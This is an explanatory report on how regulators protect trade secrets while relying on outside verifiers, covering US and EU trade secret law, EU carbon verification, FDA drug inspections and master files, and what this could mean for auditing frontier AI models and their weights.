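# How regulators accredit verifiers of trade secrets, and what could carry over to testers of frontier AI models

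## Trade secrets, verifiers and accreditation: the basic terms

Regulators often have to check facts that a company has a right to keep secret, such as how a factory makes a drug or how a security product works inside. Few regulators have enough staff to check everything themselves, and publishing the facts for anyone to check would reveal them to competitors. Regulators therefore usually rely on a verifier, an outside person or organisation that examines the secret material and reports a conclusion without disclosing the material. Accreditation is a formal decision by an authorised body that a verifier is competent and independent enough to do a defined kind of work. Carbon verification, pharmaceutical inspection, cryptographic module testing and defence auditing each handle the problem of checking secret facts differently. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose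 models at a given time, now face the same problem.

To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto, a chemical company based in Missouri, had to register it (from 1970 onwards with the Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA) and include research and test data in each application. By the time *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* reached the US Supreme Court in 1984, the company had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data in its filings. Rivals could have saved much of that cost by relying on Monsanto's results, so Monsanto kept the data under strict security. But the data were also the evidence that its products were safe, so someone outside the company had to read them, and Monsanto wanted to limit what that reader could then do with them.

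### What makes information a trade secret

US federal law sets two tests for a trade secret in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016, the second test referred to what "the public" did not know. In the Defend Trade Secrets Act, Congress replaced "the public" with people who could profit from the information, who in practice are mostly competitors.

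The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret in nearly the same way, with three requirements. People in the relevant trade must not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, notes that this wording follows the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on the subject, so firms will face similar tests in much of the world.

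Almost any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret. The American list includes formulas, prototypes and computer code, in any form of storage. No office examines or registers trade secrets as patent offices examine inventions. Trade secret law, unlike patent law, does not protect against a competitor that discovers the same thing independently or learns the secret by taking apart a product it has bought. It does forbid obtaining the secret by theft, bribery, deception or espionage, and using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence.

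### How disclosure to a verifier can destroy the secret

Because trade secret status depends on the owner's precautions, the owner can lose it through carelessness. The US Supreme Court stated in *Monsanto* that owners who reveal a trade secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential lose the property right. A company that admits a tester on an informal understanding runs this risk even if the tester behaves well. A court might find that the circumstances implied a duty of confidence, but the company would have to argue for it.

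A written duty of confidence puts the company in a much better position, because a verifier who then uses or discloses the secret without permission breaks the law in both the United States and the European Union. But the remedies work poorly after a disclosure. European Union lawmakers noted in the preamble to their directive that the holder of a secret cannot return to its earlier position once the secret is public. They added that courts should not enforce an order against a person if the information has become public for reasons unconnected with that person. The company is then left mostly with damages, and a small testing firm could not pay for the loss of a large company's most valuable secret.

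Memorised information is a harder problem than documents. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, says that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets if they meet the definition. The EU directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. Both texts concern employees, but a verifier who visits competing firms is in a similar position. Much useful knowledge falls somewhere between an inspector's experience, such as having learned over the years that a certain type of seal tends to fail, and a firm's secrets, such as the temperature at which it runs its reactor.

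### Secrets that a firm must hand to the state

Monsanto objected to two powers that Congress had given the EPA. The agency could use one company's data when judging a later application from another company, and it could disclose much of the health and safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that both powers took its property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids without just compensation. The US Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret under state law is property for this purpose. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and that varied with the date:

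- Before 22 October 1972 the pesticide statute was silent on the disclosure of health and safety data. A separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, punished federal employees for unauthorised disclosure, but the Court did not regard it as a promise of confidentiality to companies. Disclosing or using these data was not a taking.
- From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 a company could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from publishing such data or using them for another applicant. Breaking that assurance would be a taking, unless arbitration with the later applicant made good the company's loss.
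- From 1 October 1978 the statute gave a company ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, followed by a period in which others could rely on the data if they offered to pay. It also let the EPA disclose most health and safety data. Monsanto knew these terms and kept submitting data, so there was no taking.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period and would have treated public disclosure of those data as a taking too.

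The decision lets a government make disclosure to a regulator a condition of selling a product, provided that companies know the conditions and that these are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. If the government later breaks a promise of secrecy, it owes the company money. The Court lifted an order that had stopped the EPA from using its powers, because Monsanto could sue for compensation instead. Congress's 1978 rules also gave extra protection to manufacturing and quality-control processes, which the EPA could disclose only when necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The rules barred the EPA from giving data to foreign and multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. They also made wrongful disclosure a crime for contractors, including private experts whom the agency hired, as well as for government employees.

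xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing this doctrine by challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted that such a summary would reveal any real secret, but thought that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the public's interest. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too abstract. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). An appeals court heard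 the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Requiring publication demands more of a developer than requiring it to admit a verifier under a duty of confidence, so a win for xAI would not necessarily protect developers from inspection.

The EU directive on trade secrets does not affect rules that require companies to give secrets to public authorities, and it treats acquiring a secret in a statutory audit as lawful. Any duty of confidentiality on the auditor or the authority still applies.

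### Who appoints, pays and supervises whom

The EPA's own staff could read Monsanto's data. In many other fields the regulator stands further back, and a chain of organisations does the checking. The EU has written down an unusually explicit version for product safety. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body. A European Commission report on EU Monitor describes the rest of the chain: manufacturers ask independent bodies to check their products before sale, and the national accreditation body checks that those bodies are competent, impartial and independent. The typical arrangement looks like this:

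| | Who appoints or chooses it | Who pays it | Who supervises it | What sanction it faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | The national government | The verifiers it assesses, sometimes with public money added | The government, and accreditation bodies from other countries | Corrective action by the government |
| Verifier | The audited firm, from among accredited verifiers | The audited firm | The accreditation body | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of its accreditation |
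| Audited firm | No one; it chooses to enter the market | Its customers | The regulator, partly through the verifier's findings | Fines, or loss of access to the market |

The audited firm pays the verifier, and the verifier pays the accreditation body, so each supervisor is paid by the organisation it supervises. EU lawmakers tried to limit this conflict of interest at the accreditation body. It must be independent of the verifiers it assesses, free of commercial pressure and not-for-profit, and the people who decide on an accreditation must be different from those who carried out the assessment. *The European System of Accreditation*, by the Lithuanian government accreditation agency LASA, explains that national accreditation bodies also do not compete with one another. A verifier therefore has little chance to shop around for a lenient assessor, although an audited firm can usually choose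 its verifier.

People use "accreditation" loosely for several kinds of official approval, but the differences affect who is responsible for what. The EU regulation, in the consolidated text at EUR-Lex (2021), defines it as a statement by a national accreditation body that a verifier meets the requirements for "a specific conformity assessment activity". A laboratory accredited to test toys is therefore not accredited to test lifts. Certification is a statement by a certifier that a product, a management system or a person meets a standard, and an accreditation body may have assessed the certifier. LASA's *About Accreditation* lists certification alongside testing, calibration, inspection and verification as services that accredited bodies provide, and notes that EU law requires accreditation for bodies that assess certain products, including toys and lifts.

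A licence is a government's permission to do something. Monsanto's pesticide registrations were licences, but a farmer could not use them to judge the competence of the laboratory that produced the test data. In state inspection, government officials carry out the inspections themselves. Their authority comes from statute, so they need no accreditation, although some inspectorates seek it to show that they work to a common standard.

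Accreditation bodies assess verifiers against international standards, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes with its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC. Four of them cover most of the work that matters for trade secrets:

- ISO/IEC 17011 is for the accreditation bodies themselves.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. Inspection, as ISO (2026) describes it, means examining an item such as a product, plant, process or service and determining whether it conforms to requirements.
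- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories that test or calibrate.
- ISO/IEC 17029 is for bodies that check claims, for example a company's statement of its own greenhouse gas emissions.

The new edition of the inspection standard was published on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years from that date to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guide from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. The previous edition sorted inspection bodies into three types by their degree of independence, with Type A for those independent of all the parties. The new one has only Type A and "Type non-A", according to *ISO/IEC 17020:2026*, a summary from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. All four standards set requirements for impartiality and confidentiality, but they are generic, so each industry's rules have to settle how far into a firm's secrets a verifier must look.

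### Three questions for any regime

We can compare regimes as different as carbon verification and defence auditing by asking what access the verifier gets, what keeps the verifier independent, and what protects the trade secret.

Protecting trade secrets can conflict with getting a reliable, independent opinion. A verifier who sees more can reach a firmer conclusion but can also leak more. A company can protect its secrets by admitting only a few people it knows and trusts, but people who depend on that trust for their next contract are poorly placed to give an independent opinion. Strict background checks reduce the risk of leaks but also shrink the pool of possible verifiers, which makes it harder to replace one who has grown too close to the company. So a regime with strong secrecy rules may still be weak if the verifier sees little or has reason to please the company.

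### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers its developer sets by training it on data. A large language model has billions or more. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to produce the reply. Almost everything the model can do is in the weights, and the software that runs them is fairly standard. Weights fit both the American and the European definition of a trade secret as long as the developer guards them. A company that publishes its weights, as the makers of open-weight models do, can no longer claim them as a trade secret.

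Many tests do not need access to a model's internals. In black-box testing, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, suggests that this may be enough to tell whether an application discriminates unlawfully. Estimating the damage a malicious user could do may take much more access. NTIA quotes a comment from ARC, an AI safety organisation, which argued that auditors must be able to simulate the access of someone who had stolen the model. A thief with the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals, and a tester who can only type questions cannot find out how well that would work. White-box access, which lets a tester examine or alter the model's internals, makes such tests possible. NTIA also warned that outside access can endanger trade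 secrets and the controls that prevent misuse, and concluded that researchers should be vetted before they see certain components.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but stolen model weights are much easier to use than a stolen recipe. A competitor who steals a recipe still has to buy ingredients, build a plant and learn to run it, and for a drug or a pesticide must then get a licence. Even with a complete set of factory drawings, a competitor is years away from a product. Weights are a finished product in a file, and a copy works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers, which cost far less than the original training. The developer still has its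 own copy, so the theft may leave nothing visibly missing.

Model weights are easier to protect than a recipe in one respect, because an inspector can memorise a recipe but not billions of numbers. To take the weights, a tester has to copy the file through a disk, cable or account that the company can monitor. Training methods are more like a recipe, because a tester who reads about them will remember some of the details.

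## What the rules require of carbon verifiers

A carbon verifier mostly sees secrets that a person can remember, such as which fuels a factory burns and how much it makes with them. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, a factory must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits in a year, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. Allowances cost money, so a factory has a reason to understate its emissions. Many factories also receive free allowances in proportion to their output, which gives them a reason to overstate output. The factory must therefore send the regulator a verifier's report along with its own. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* sets the rules for verifiers and for the bodies that accredit them.

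### One verification from contract to opinion

Before agreeing to verify a cement works' emissions, a verifier must check that its accreditation covers cement and that it can assemble a competent team, and work out how many hours the job needs. The contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if the data are more complicated than expected or contain errors. Under a fixed fee, every additional check would reduce the verifier's profit.

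The company then hands over its emissions permit, the monitoring plan that the regulator approved, a description of how data travel from meter to report, its own risk assessment, its correspondence with the regulator and the emissions report itself. It must also provide any other information the verifier needs, so it cannot refuse a document merely because the regulation does not name it. If the company withholds too much, the verifier can conclude that the scope of its work was too limited and decline to approve the report.

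The verifier next does a risk analysis to decide what to check most closely. Under the regulation, the risk of a wrong opinion depends on three other risks: that a figure is wrong to begin with, that the company's controls miss the error, and that the verifier misses it too. Auditors commonly multiply the three. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a fuel figure has a 40% chance of a serious error, that the company's controls miss 25% of such errors, and that the verifier's tests miss 20% of the errors that the controls miss. The chance of a wrong opinion is then 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2%. If the company had no working controls, the verifier could miss no more than 5% of errors to keep that chance at 2%. The regulation gives no formula or target, and requires only that the verifier reduce the risk to "an acceptable level".

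The verifier can test a sample of the data if the risk analysis justifies it. It traces figures to primary sources such as meter readings, repeats calculations, compares the data with outside sources and looks for unexplained jumps from year to year. When it finds an error in a sample, it must ask the company what caused it and decide whether to enlarge the sample.

The verifier must also visit the site to see whether the meters work, interview staff and check that the plan has not left out a source of emissions. It can skip the visit at certain simple plants, such as small or medium-sized ones that burn only natural gas and measure it with meters under official control. The regulator must usually approve this. A verifier can never skip the visit in its first year with a plant, or if it did not visit in either of the two previous reporting periods.

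The company has to correct the errors the verifier reports. If any remain, the verifier judges whether they are material, meaning serious enough to matter. An error is automatically material if it exceeds 2% of reported emissions at plants emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year, or 5% at smaller plants. For the cement works, the threshold is 16,000 tonnes. The verifier may also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or the circumstances.

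Before the verifier issues its report, a reviewer who took no part in the work reads the whole file and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This reviewer, whom the regulation calls independent, is independent only of the team that did the work. The verifier appoints the reviewer and may not outsource the review.

The verifier can approve a company's emissions report only with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the report contains no material error. It must state this conclusion positively, which is a stronger claim than saying it noticed nothing wrong. If it can't approve the report, it gives the reason, which may be uncorrected material errors, too little evidence, or breaches of the monitoring plan that leave the figures unclear. The verifier gives its verification report to the company, which submits it to the regulator.

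### Who sees the production data

The evidence behind a tonnage figure can reveal a good deal about a factory's costs, though the figure itself reveals little. A competitor who knew how much fuel a plant bought and how much cement it made could work out its energy efficiency. Companies that receive free allowances also report their yearly output to the regulator, divided by product or process, and some must show energy audits listing possible investments to their verifier. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) added checks on companies' climate-neutrality plans, which set out future investments and targets.

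| Document | What it could tell a competitor | Who sees it outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Fuels, materials, equipment and meters | Verifier and regulator |
| Invoices, supply contracts and meter readings | Suppliers, prices and running patterns | Verifier |
| Annual activity level report | Output, by product or process | Verifier and regulator |
| Climate-neutrality plan | Planned investments and targets | Verifier and regulator |
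| Verifier's internal file | Potentially any of the above | Accreditation body, and the regulator on request |
| Verification report | Total emissions or output, and uncorrected errors | Regulator, and in part some fuel suppliers |
| Yearly emissions total | Very little | Everyone |

The entry for fuel suppliers comes from a recent addition to the rules. When a company gives its supplier certain fuel data for the supplier's own emissions report, it must also pass on relevant findings from the verification report. These can include uncorrected errors and recommendations for improvement.

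The EU publishes each plant's verified yearly emissions in its registry. Members of the public can also ask the regulator for the emissions report, and the EU's monitoring rules let the company mark the parts it considers commercially sensitive. A 2003 EU directive on environmental information lets an authority withhold commercial secrets unless the request concerns emissions into the environment. In a 2016 pesticide case, the EU's Court of Justice read the emissions exception broadly, to include data that let the public check whether an authority had assessed emissions correctly. A company can therefore expect its invoices to stay private, but can be less sure about the figures it used to calculate its emissions.

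### The duty of confidentiality

The single sentence of Article 42(3) in the European Commission's 2018 regulation requires verifiers to protect the confidentiality of what they learn, following a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopted at the Commission's request. For emissions verifiers, it is ISO 14065, whose 2020 edition builds on ISO/IEC 17029, the general standard for bodies that check claims.

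ISO/IEC 17029 makes the verifier responsible, through legally enforceable agreements, for all information it obtains or creates during the work. The verifier must treat this information as confidential unless the client has published it or agreed to its release, and must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public. If a law compels disclosure, the verifier must inform the client unless the law forbids doing so. The duty of confidentiality also applies to contractors, committee members and anyone else who acts for the verifier.

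These duties require the verifier to keep information confidential but leave the practical precautions up to it. The regulation requires "adequate arrangements" but does not specify whether a verifier may copy production data onto its own computers, how it must store the data or when it must delete them. Other rules push the verifier to keep more, because its file must contain enough evidence for the reviewer and the accreditation body to judge the work. The regulator can also demand access to the file. Each additional check on the verifier means that someone else sees the company's data. This is probably tolerable for fuel and output figures, which lose value within a few years, but it would be much riskier for model weights.

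### Independence from a paying client

Article 43 bars a verifier from checking a company's report if any part of the same legal entity advised on the monitoring method, drafted the monitoring plan or the report, or gave technical help with the system that records emissions. The European Commission's 2025 amendment extended the ban for climate-neutrality reports, so a firm that advised on the investments in a company's plan cannot later verify that the company met its targets.

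A verifier may not own the company it checks or belong to it, and a conflict of interest arises if the two share:

- owners, governance, managers or staff
- resources or finances
- contracts or marketing.

Similar tests apply to consultancies with ties to the verifier, because a verifier could otherwise evade the ban on advice by sending the client to a sister consultancy. Paying commission for referrals counts as such a tie. A verifier must also be independent of bodies that trade emission allowances.

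The rotation rule applies to the lead auditor, who runs the verification team, but not to the verifier that employs them. After verifying a plant for five consecutive years, a lead auditor must take a three-year break from it. For an airline or other aircraft operator, the break comes after six annual verifications. The verifier can keep the client indefinitely by putting another employee in charge, although from the second year it must consider whether familiarity threatens its impartiality and take steps to reduce that risk. A new lead auditor may notice what the old one had stopped questioning, but the verifier still has an incentive to keep the client.

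Article 43 allows the usual arrangement, in which the client chooses and pays the verifier. It does not limit how much of a verifier's income may come from one client, and none of its tests treats the fee as a conflict of interest. Researchers have studied whether verifiers report honestly under this arrangement in several industries, including carbon offset auditing. The EU addresses the risk of dishonest reporting mainly by supervising verifiers.

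### How accreditation bodies assess and punish verifiers

Each EU country's national accreditation body accredits verifiers by type of activity. One group covers cement, lime, glass and ceramics, another covers oil refining, and a verifier needs a separate accreditation to check data on free allowances. The accreditation body's assessors read the applicant's procedures, examine a sample of files at its office, and watch its staff carry out verifications, which the regulation calls witnessing. Assessors can then see whether an auditor asks hard questions, which even a well-kept file may not show. Because they also enter the client's factory, the accreditation body has its own duty of confidentiality.

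A certificate lasts at most five years. The accreditation body must visit the verifier's office and watch its staff at work every year, and it can order an extra assessment at any time. By 15 November, each verifier sends the accreditation body a list of planned verifications with dates, places and team members, so it can choose which ones to attend. The regulator reports to the accreditation body at least once a year on the quality of each verifier's work. If the regulator finds a breach, the accreditation body must treat the finding as a complaint and respond within three months.

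Under the European Commission's regulation, the accreditation body must suspend a verifier or narrow the scope of its accreditation after a serious breach or repeated failures. It must withdraw accreditation if the verifier does not fix the problem, if a court convicts a senior manager or a member of the verification staff of fraud, or if the verifier deliberately gives false information or conceals information. These decisions take effect as soon as the verifier receives notice, although it can appeal. A public database lists every accredited verifier and any sanctions against it.

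A serious leak of a client's secrets would break Article 42(3), so the accreditation body would have to at least suspend the verifier's accreditation or narrow its scope. The regulation does not list such a leak among the grounds for compulsory withdrawal, and it gives the accreditation body no power to fine the verifier or compensate the client. The client would have to seek compensation under its contract or trade secret law.

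### Who checks the accreditation bodies

National accreditation bodies could compete by being lenient, because a certificate from one EU country is valid in all the others. The EU counters this with peer evaluation, in which teams from other countries' accreditation bodies examine whether a body assesses verifiers properly and meets the rules on its own independence, which forbid it to sell consultancy or own shares in a verifier. The evaluators need specific knowledge of emissions trading. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies organises the evaluations and must publish the results. Member states must accept certificates from a body that has passed. If a body falls short, its national government must ensure that it corrects the problem. European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026* (2026) lists, by field, the bodies that have signed the association's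 mutual recognition agreement.

Peer evaluation suits a field in which few outsiders understand the work. The evaluators can recognize a weak assessment because they carry out assessments themselves. But they may avoid harsh findings because their own bodies will also be evaluated by peers.

### Factories outside the EU

Since 1 January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports such as cement, steel, aluminium and fertiliser. If an importer wants to use a foreign factory's actual emissions, a verifier must check them. EU officials have no general right to inspect factories outside the EU, so the rules rely on the factory's consent and on the EU's control over who may act as a verifier. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) lets verifiers from any country apply for accreditation, but only from an accreditation body in the EU. European Accreditation is publishing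 a directory of the national bodies that intend to offer this service, because some may lack the capacity to assess applicants abroad. Verifiers already accredited to check factories in the EU can apply to extend their accreditation to cover this work.

Most of the requirements follow the 2018 regulation, including the site visit, the independent reviewer, annual witnessing and the ban on checking one's own advice. The border rules cite ISO/IEC 17029 directly, and several of their provisions bear on secrecy:

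- The verifier needs the factory's consent before it brings in an outside firm to do part of the work.
- Accreditation bodies owe professional secrecy for the emissions and verification reports they receive, and may disclose them only where EU or national law requires it.
- If the factory has joined the EU's electronic registry for the scheme, the Commission and national regulators can demand the verifier's internal file, usually through the registry and within 30 days.
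- A factory that buys in materials, such as pig iron for steelmaking, must where applicable give its verifier the verification reports on those materials.

Under the last provision, a report on one factory can reach the factory's customer and that customer's verifier. From 2027, verifiers must issue their reports in the registry and in English.

The border rules are looser on rotation. After five annual verifications of a plant, a lead auditor must take the three-year break only if no other lead auditor verified the plant during that time, so having a colleague lead for one year appears to be enough to avoid it. The border rules are stricter on accreditation bodies, and a body that fails its peer evaluation must stop all work under them until it passes.

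The EU's power over a foreign verifier depends on how much that verifier values the European market. A verifier that loses its accreditation can no longer work under the scheme, which should matter a great deal to a firm that specialises in it. Losing accreditation would do little to deter a firm that had decided to sell a steelmaker's production data and close down.

### California's rotation of whole firms

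California's emissions trading system relies less on separate institutions. The state's Air Resources Board both receives the emissions reports and accredits the verification firms and individual verifiers. Under the version of its reporting regulation that took effect in April 2019, a company may not use the same verification firm for more than six consecutive years, and must then wait at least three years before using it again. Changing the lead auditor does not restart the six-year count. The limit gives the firm less reason to please the client, because it knows it will lose the client by a fixed date anyway.

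California also reviews conflicts of interest before the work starts. The verification firm rates the risk of a conflict in its own relationship with the client, submits the evaluation to the Board, and cannot begin until the Board agrees. The risk is high, and the firm cannot take the job, if in the previous five years it helped design the client's emissions data system or shared managers with the client. The risk is low if there is no such tie and any other services the firm sold the client in those years were worth less than 20% of the verification fee. Cases in between require a plan to reduce the risk, such as removing particular people from the team. The EU's Article 43 lists many of the same ties but sets no look-back period or percentage. The verifier applies the tests itself, and the accreditation body checks afterwards.

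Rotating whole firms spreads the client's secrets more widely. Over twelve years, a Californian factory has to open its records to at least two verification firms, each of which may keep a file, while a European factory can stay with one. A company with valuable secrets has a legitimate reason to prefer the European rule, but a company may also prefer it because it has found a lenient verifier.

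## What the rules require of pharmaceutical inspectors

Most drug factory inspectors are government officials, so drug regulators largely avoid the problem of a verifier who wants to keep a client. A factory does not choose its inspectors and cannot switch to more lenient ones. In the United States, inspectors work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in the European Union, they work for the medicines authority of a member state. No accreditation body supervises them. The nearest equivalent is that one country's authority assesses another's before relying on its inspections.

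Inspectors check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, rules on cleanliness, equipment, testing and records meant to keep the quality of every batch the same. To do this, they must see the production process, which may be the firm's most valuable secret.

### What an FDA inspector may see

Section 374 of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets FDA officers enter a drug factory at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and handing over a written notice. They may examine everything there that bears on a possible violation of drug law, including records, processes and controls. The section has no exception for trade secrets, so an inspector can read a drug's formula. It excludes financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, and some research data. A carbon verifier, whose evidence includes invoices and supply contracts, often sees more of a factory's commercial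 data than an FDA inspector does.

Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand that a firm send it records, at the firm's expense, before a visit or instead of one. This saves travel but puts a copy of the secret on the FDA's systems. An inspector who takes a sample must leave a receipt describing it. The section doesn't require a receipt for documents copied during a visit, so the firm has to keep its own list of them.

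The FDA cannot force a foreign factory to admit its inspectors, but the United States can refuse the products of a factory that turns them away. *Medical Devices* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this power over foreign device makers.

### The inspector's personal duty of secrecy

Under the EU's carbon rules, the duty of confidentiality falls on the verification firm, which can lose its accreditation. But an FDA inspector who leaks a trade secret can go to prison under either of two criminal laws. Section 331(j) of title 21 of the U.S. Code is part of food and drug law, while the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18, covers the whole federal government.

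| | Section 331(j) | Section 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone who acquires the information under the FDA's inspection powers and certain other powers | Federal officers and employees, and some private-sector staff on assignment to an agency |
| What is protected | Methods and processes that are trade secrets | Trade secrets, processes, operations, equipment and financial details |
| What is forbidden | Revealing the information outside the health department, except to a court in a food and drug case; using it for one's own advantage | Disclosing the information without legal authority |
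| Maximum penalty | One year in prison, a $1,000 fine, or both | One year in prison, a fine, or both, and removal from office |

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for food and drug law raises the maximum penalty under section 331(j) to three years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both, for repeat offenders and those who intended to defraud or mislead. A general sentencing law from the 1980s allows higher fines of up to $100,000 for the basic offence and $250,000 for the aggravated one.

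Section 331(j) partly addresses the problem of memorised secrets. It applies to "any person" and forbids using secrets as well as disclosing them, so an inspector who joins a competitor and applies a process learned on a visit commits a crime. This would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that the process came from the inspector's memory and not from the competitor's own research.

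Under section 379 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, the FDA may also give confidential commercial information to contractors who need it for their work, if they take the security precautions that the department sets by regulation. Section 331(j) covers information acquired this way too, so a contractor faces the same criminal penalties as an inspector. Neither criminal law compensates a firm whose secret leaks.

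### A process the buyer never sees

A drug maker often buys its active ingredient from another company. Suppose the supplier has found a way to crystallise the ingredient without a harmful impurity. The regulator needs to know how the method works before it can approve the drug, but the supplier does not want to tell the drug maker, which could copy the method or take it to a cheaper supplier.

In the United States, the supplier can put the method in a drug master file, which it sends directly to the FDA. The FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* explains that other companies can refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. The supplier writes a letter authorising a particular drug maker to refer to the file, and the drug maker includes a copy in its application. The FDA cannot open the file until it has that letter, according to *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson,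 2026), a presentation by an FDA supervisor. If the reviewer then finds a problem, the FDA sends the details to the supplier and tells the drug maker only that the file is deficient. Inspectors who visit the supplier's plant can compare what they see with what the file describes.

The FDA reviews the contents of a master file in connection with each application that refers to them, because an impurity that is harmless in a skin cream might matter in an injection. It does not approve or reject the file itself. Filing is voluntary, and suppliers also use master files for things other than active ingredients. According to the FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, for example, a packaging manufacturer can file the composition of its material if it considers the composition proprietary.

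The EU's version, the active substance master file, has two parts. The applicant's part outlines the manufacturing method and describes the impurities that the drug maker should test for. The supplier gives it to both the drug maker and the regulator. The restricted part contains the detailed conditions of each step, and the supplier sends it only to the regulator.

Both systems keep the secret from the drug maker that buys the ingredient, but this makes it harder for the drug maker to check its supplier. The drug maker is responsible for the medicine but cannot fully examine how the supplier made the main ingredient. It can test what arrives and audit the supplier's plant as far as their contract allows, but only the regulator can compare the full process with the finished drug. The EU's division into two parts seems the better compromise, because the drug maker at least learns what could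 go wrong. A company that builds a product on another developer's AI model has a similar problem, since it is responsible for the product but usually cannot examine the model.

### How trade secrets came to cross borders

Section 331(j) lets an FDA employee reveal a secret process to colleagues in the department but not to a foreign regulator. So for years the FDA removed trade secrets from its inspection reports before sending them to Europe, unless the firm had consented in writing. European regulators sent the FDA their full reports. Schwartz (2017) noted in *Another Brick in the Wall*, a post on an FDA law blog, that the redacted reports were of limited use to a European regulator deciding whether to act against an American factory.

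Congress changed this in 2012. The FDA may now share trade secrets from drug inspections without the firm's consent, on conditions that section 379 of the U.S. Code sets out:

- The head of the FDA, who cannot delegate the decision, must certify that the foreign government has the authority to protect trade secrets and has demonstrated that it can.
- The foreign government must agree in writing to keep the information from disclosure until the company gives written permission or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency.
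- The foreign government must have its own authority to obtain the information, and may use it only for civil regulatory purposes.

The last condition limits the harm to firms, because a foreign regulator receives only what it could have demanded itself and may not pass an American firm's process to a manufacturer in its own country. The test is stricter for information that does not come from inspections. Before sharing it, the FDA must have reasonable grounds to believe that a drug could cause serious harm or death.

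The FDA took five years to certify its European counterparts, and Schwartz presumed that it had been unwilling or unable to do so earlier. On 23 August 2017 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates medicines regulation in the EU, announced a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to share full reports with the EMA and the European Commission's health department. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reported the same day that the FDA still needed a similar commitment from each member state, whose officials do most of the inspecting.

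The confidentiality commitment, which the FDA publishes, does not guarantee secrecy. If someone requests the documents under the EU's access-to-documents law, the two European bodies promise to rely "in good faith" on any appropriate exception, such as the one for commercial interests. The EU's courts ultimately decide what those exceptions cover. The FDA made a firmer promise to the United Kingdom's regulator of veterinary medicines in October 2017. It agreed not to publish shared information without the owner's written authorisation, unless the British regulator stated in writing that the information was no longer confidential. Both texts disclaim any legal rights or obligations under international law.

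A regulator that leaks therefore mainly risks losing access to the other regulator's reports. That probably strongly deters authorities that rely on each other every week, but it doesn't help a company whose process has already leaked. Each authority that holds a copy is also another target for theft, and hackers stole files from the EMA in 2020.

### How one inspectorate assesses another

The two sides had been inspecting the same factories, sometimes within the same year, and wanted to exchange full reports so that they could stop duplicating inspections. *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, distinguishes reliance, in which a regulator considers another authority's report but makes its own decision, from recognition, in which it accepts the other authority's decision as its own. The academies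 concluded that authorities can formally recognise each other's reports as equivalent to their own only if those reports arrive complete and essentially unredacted.

The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's drug inspections, but they never fully carried out the agreement. They amended it in 2017, and the new version took effect that November. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) lists what an authority needs to count as "capable": legal power to inspect, enough resources, trained inspectors, proper handling of conflicts of interest, and the means to act against dangerous drugs. The authority's procedures need not be identical to the FDA's.

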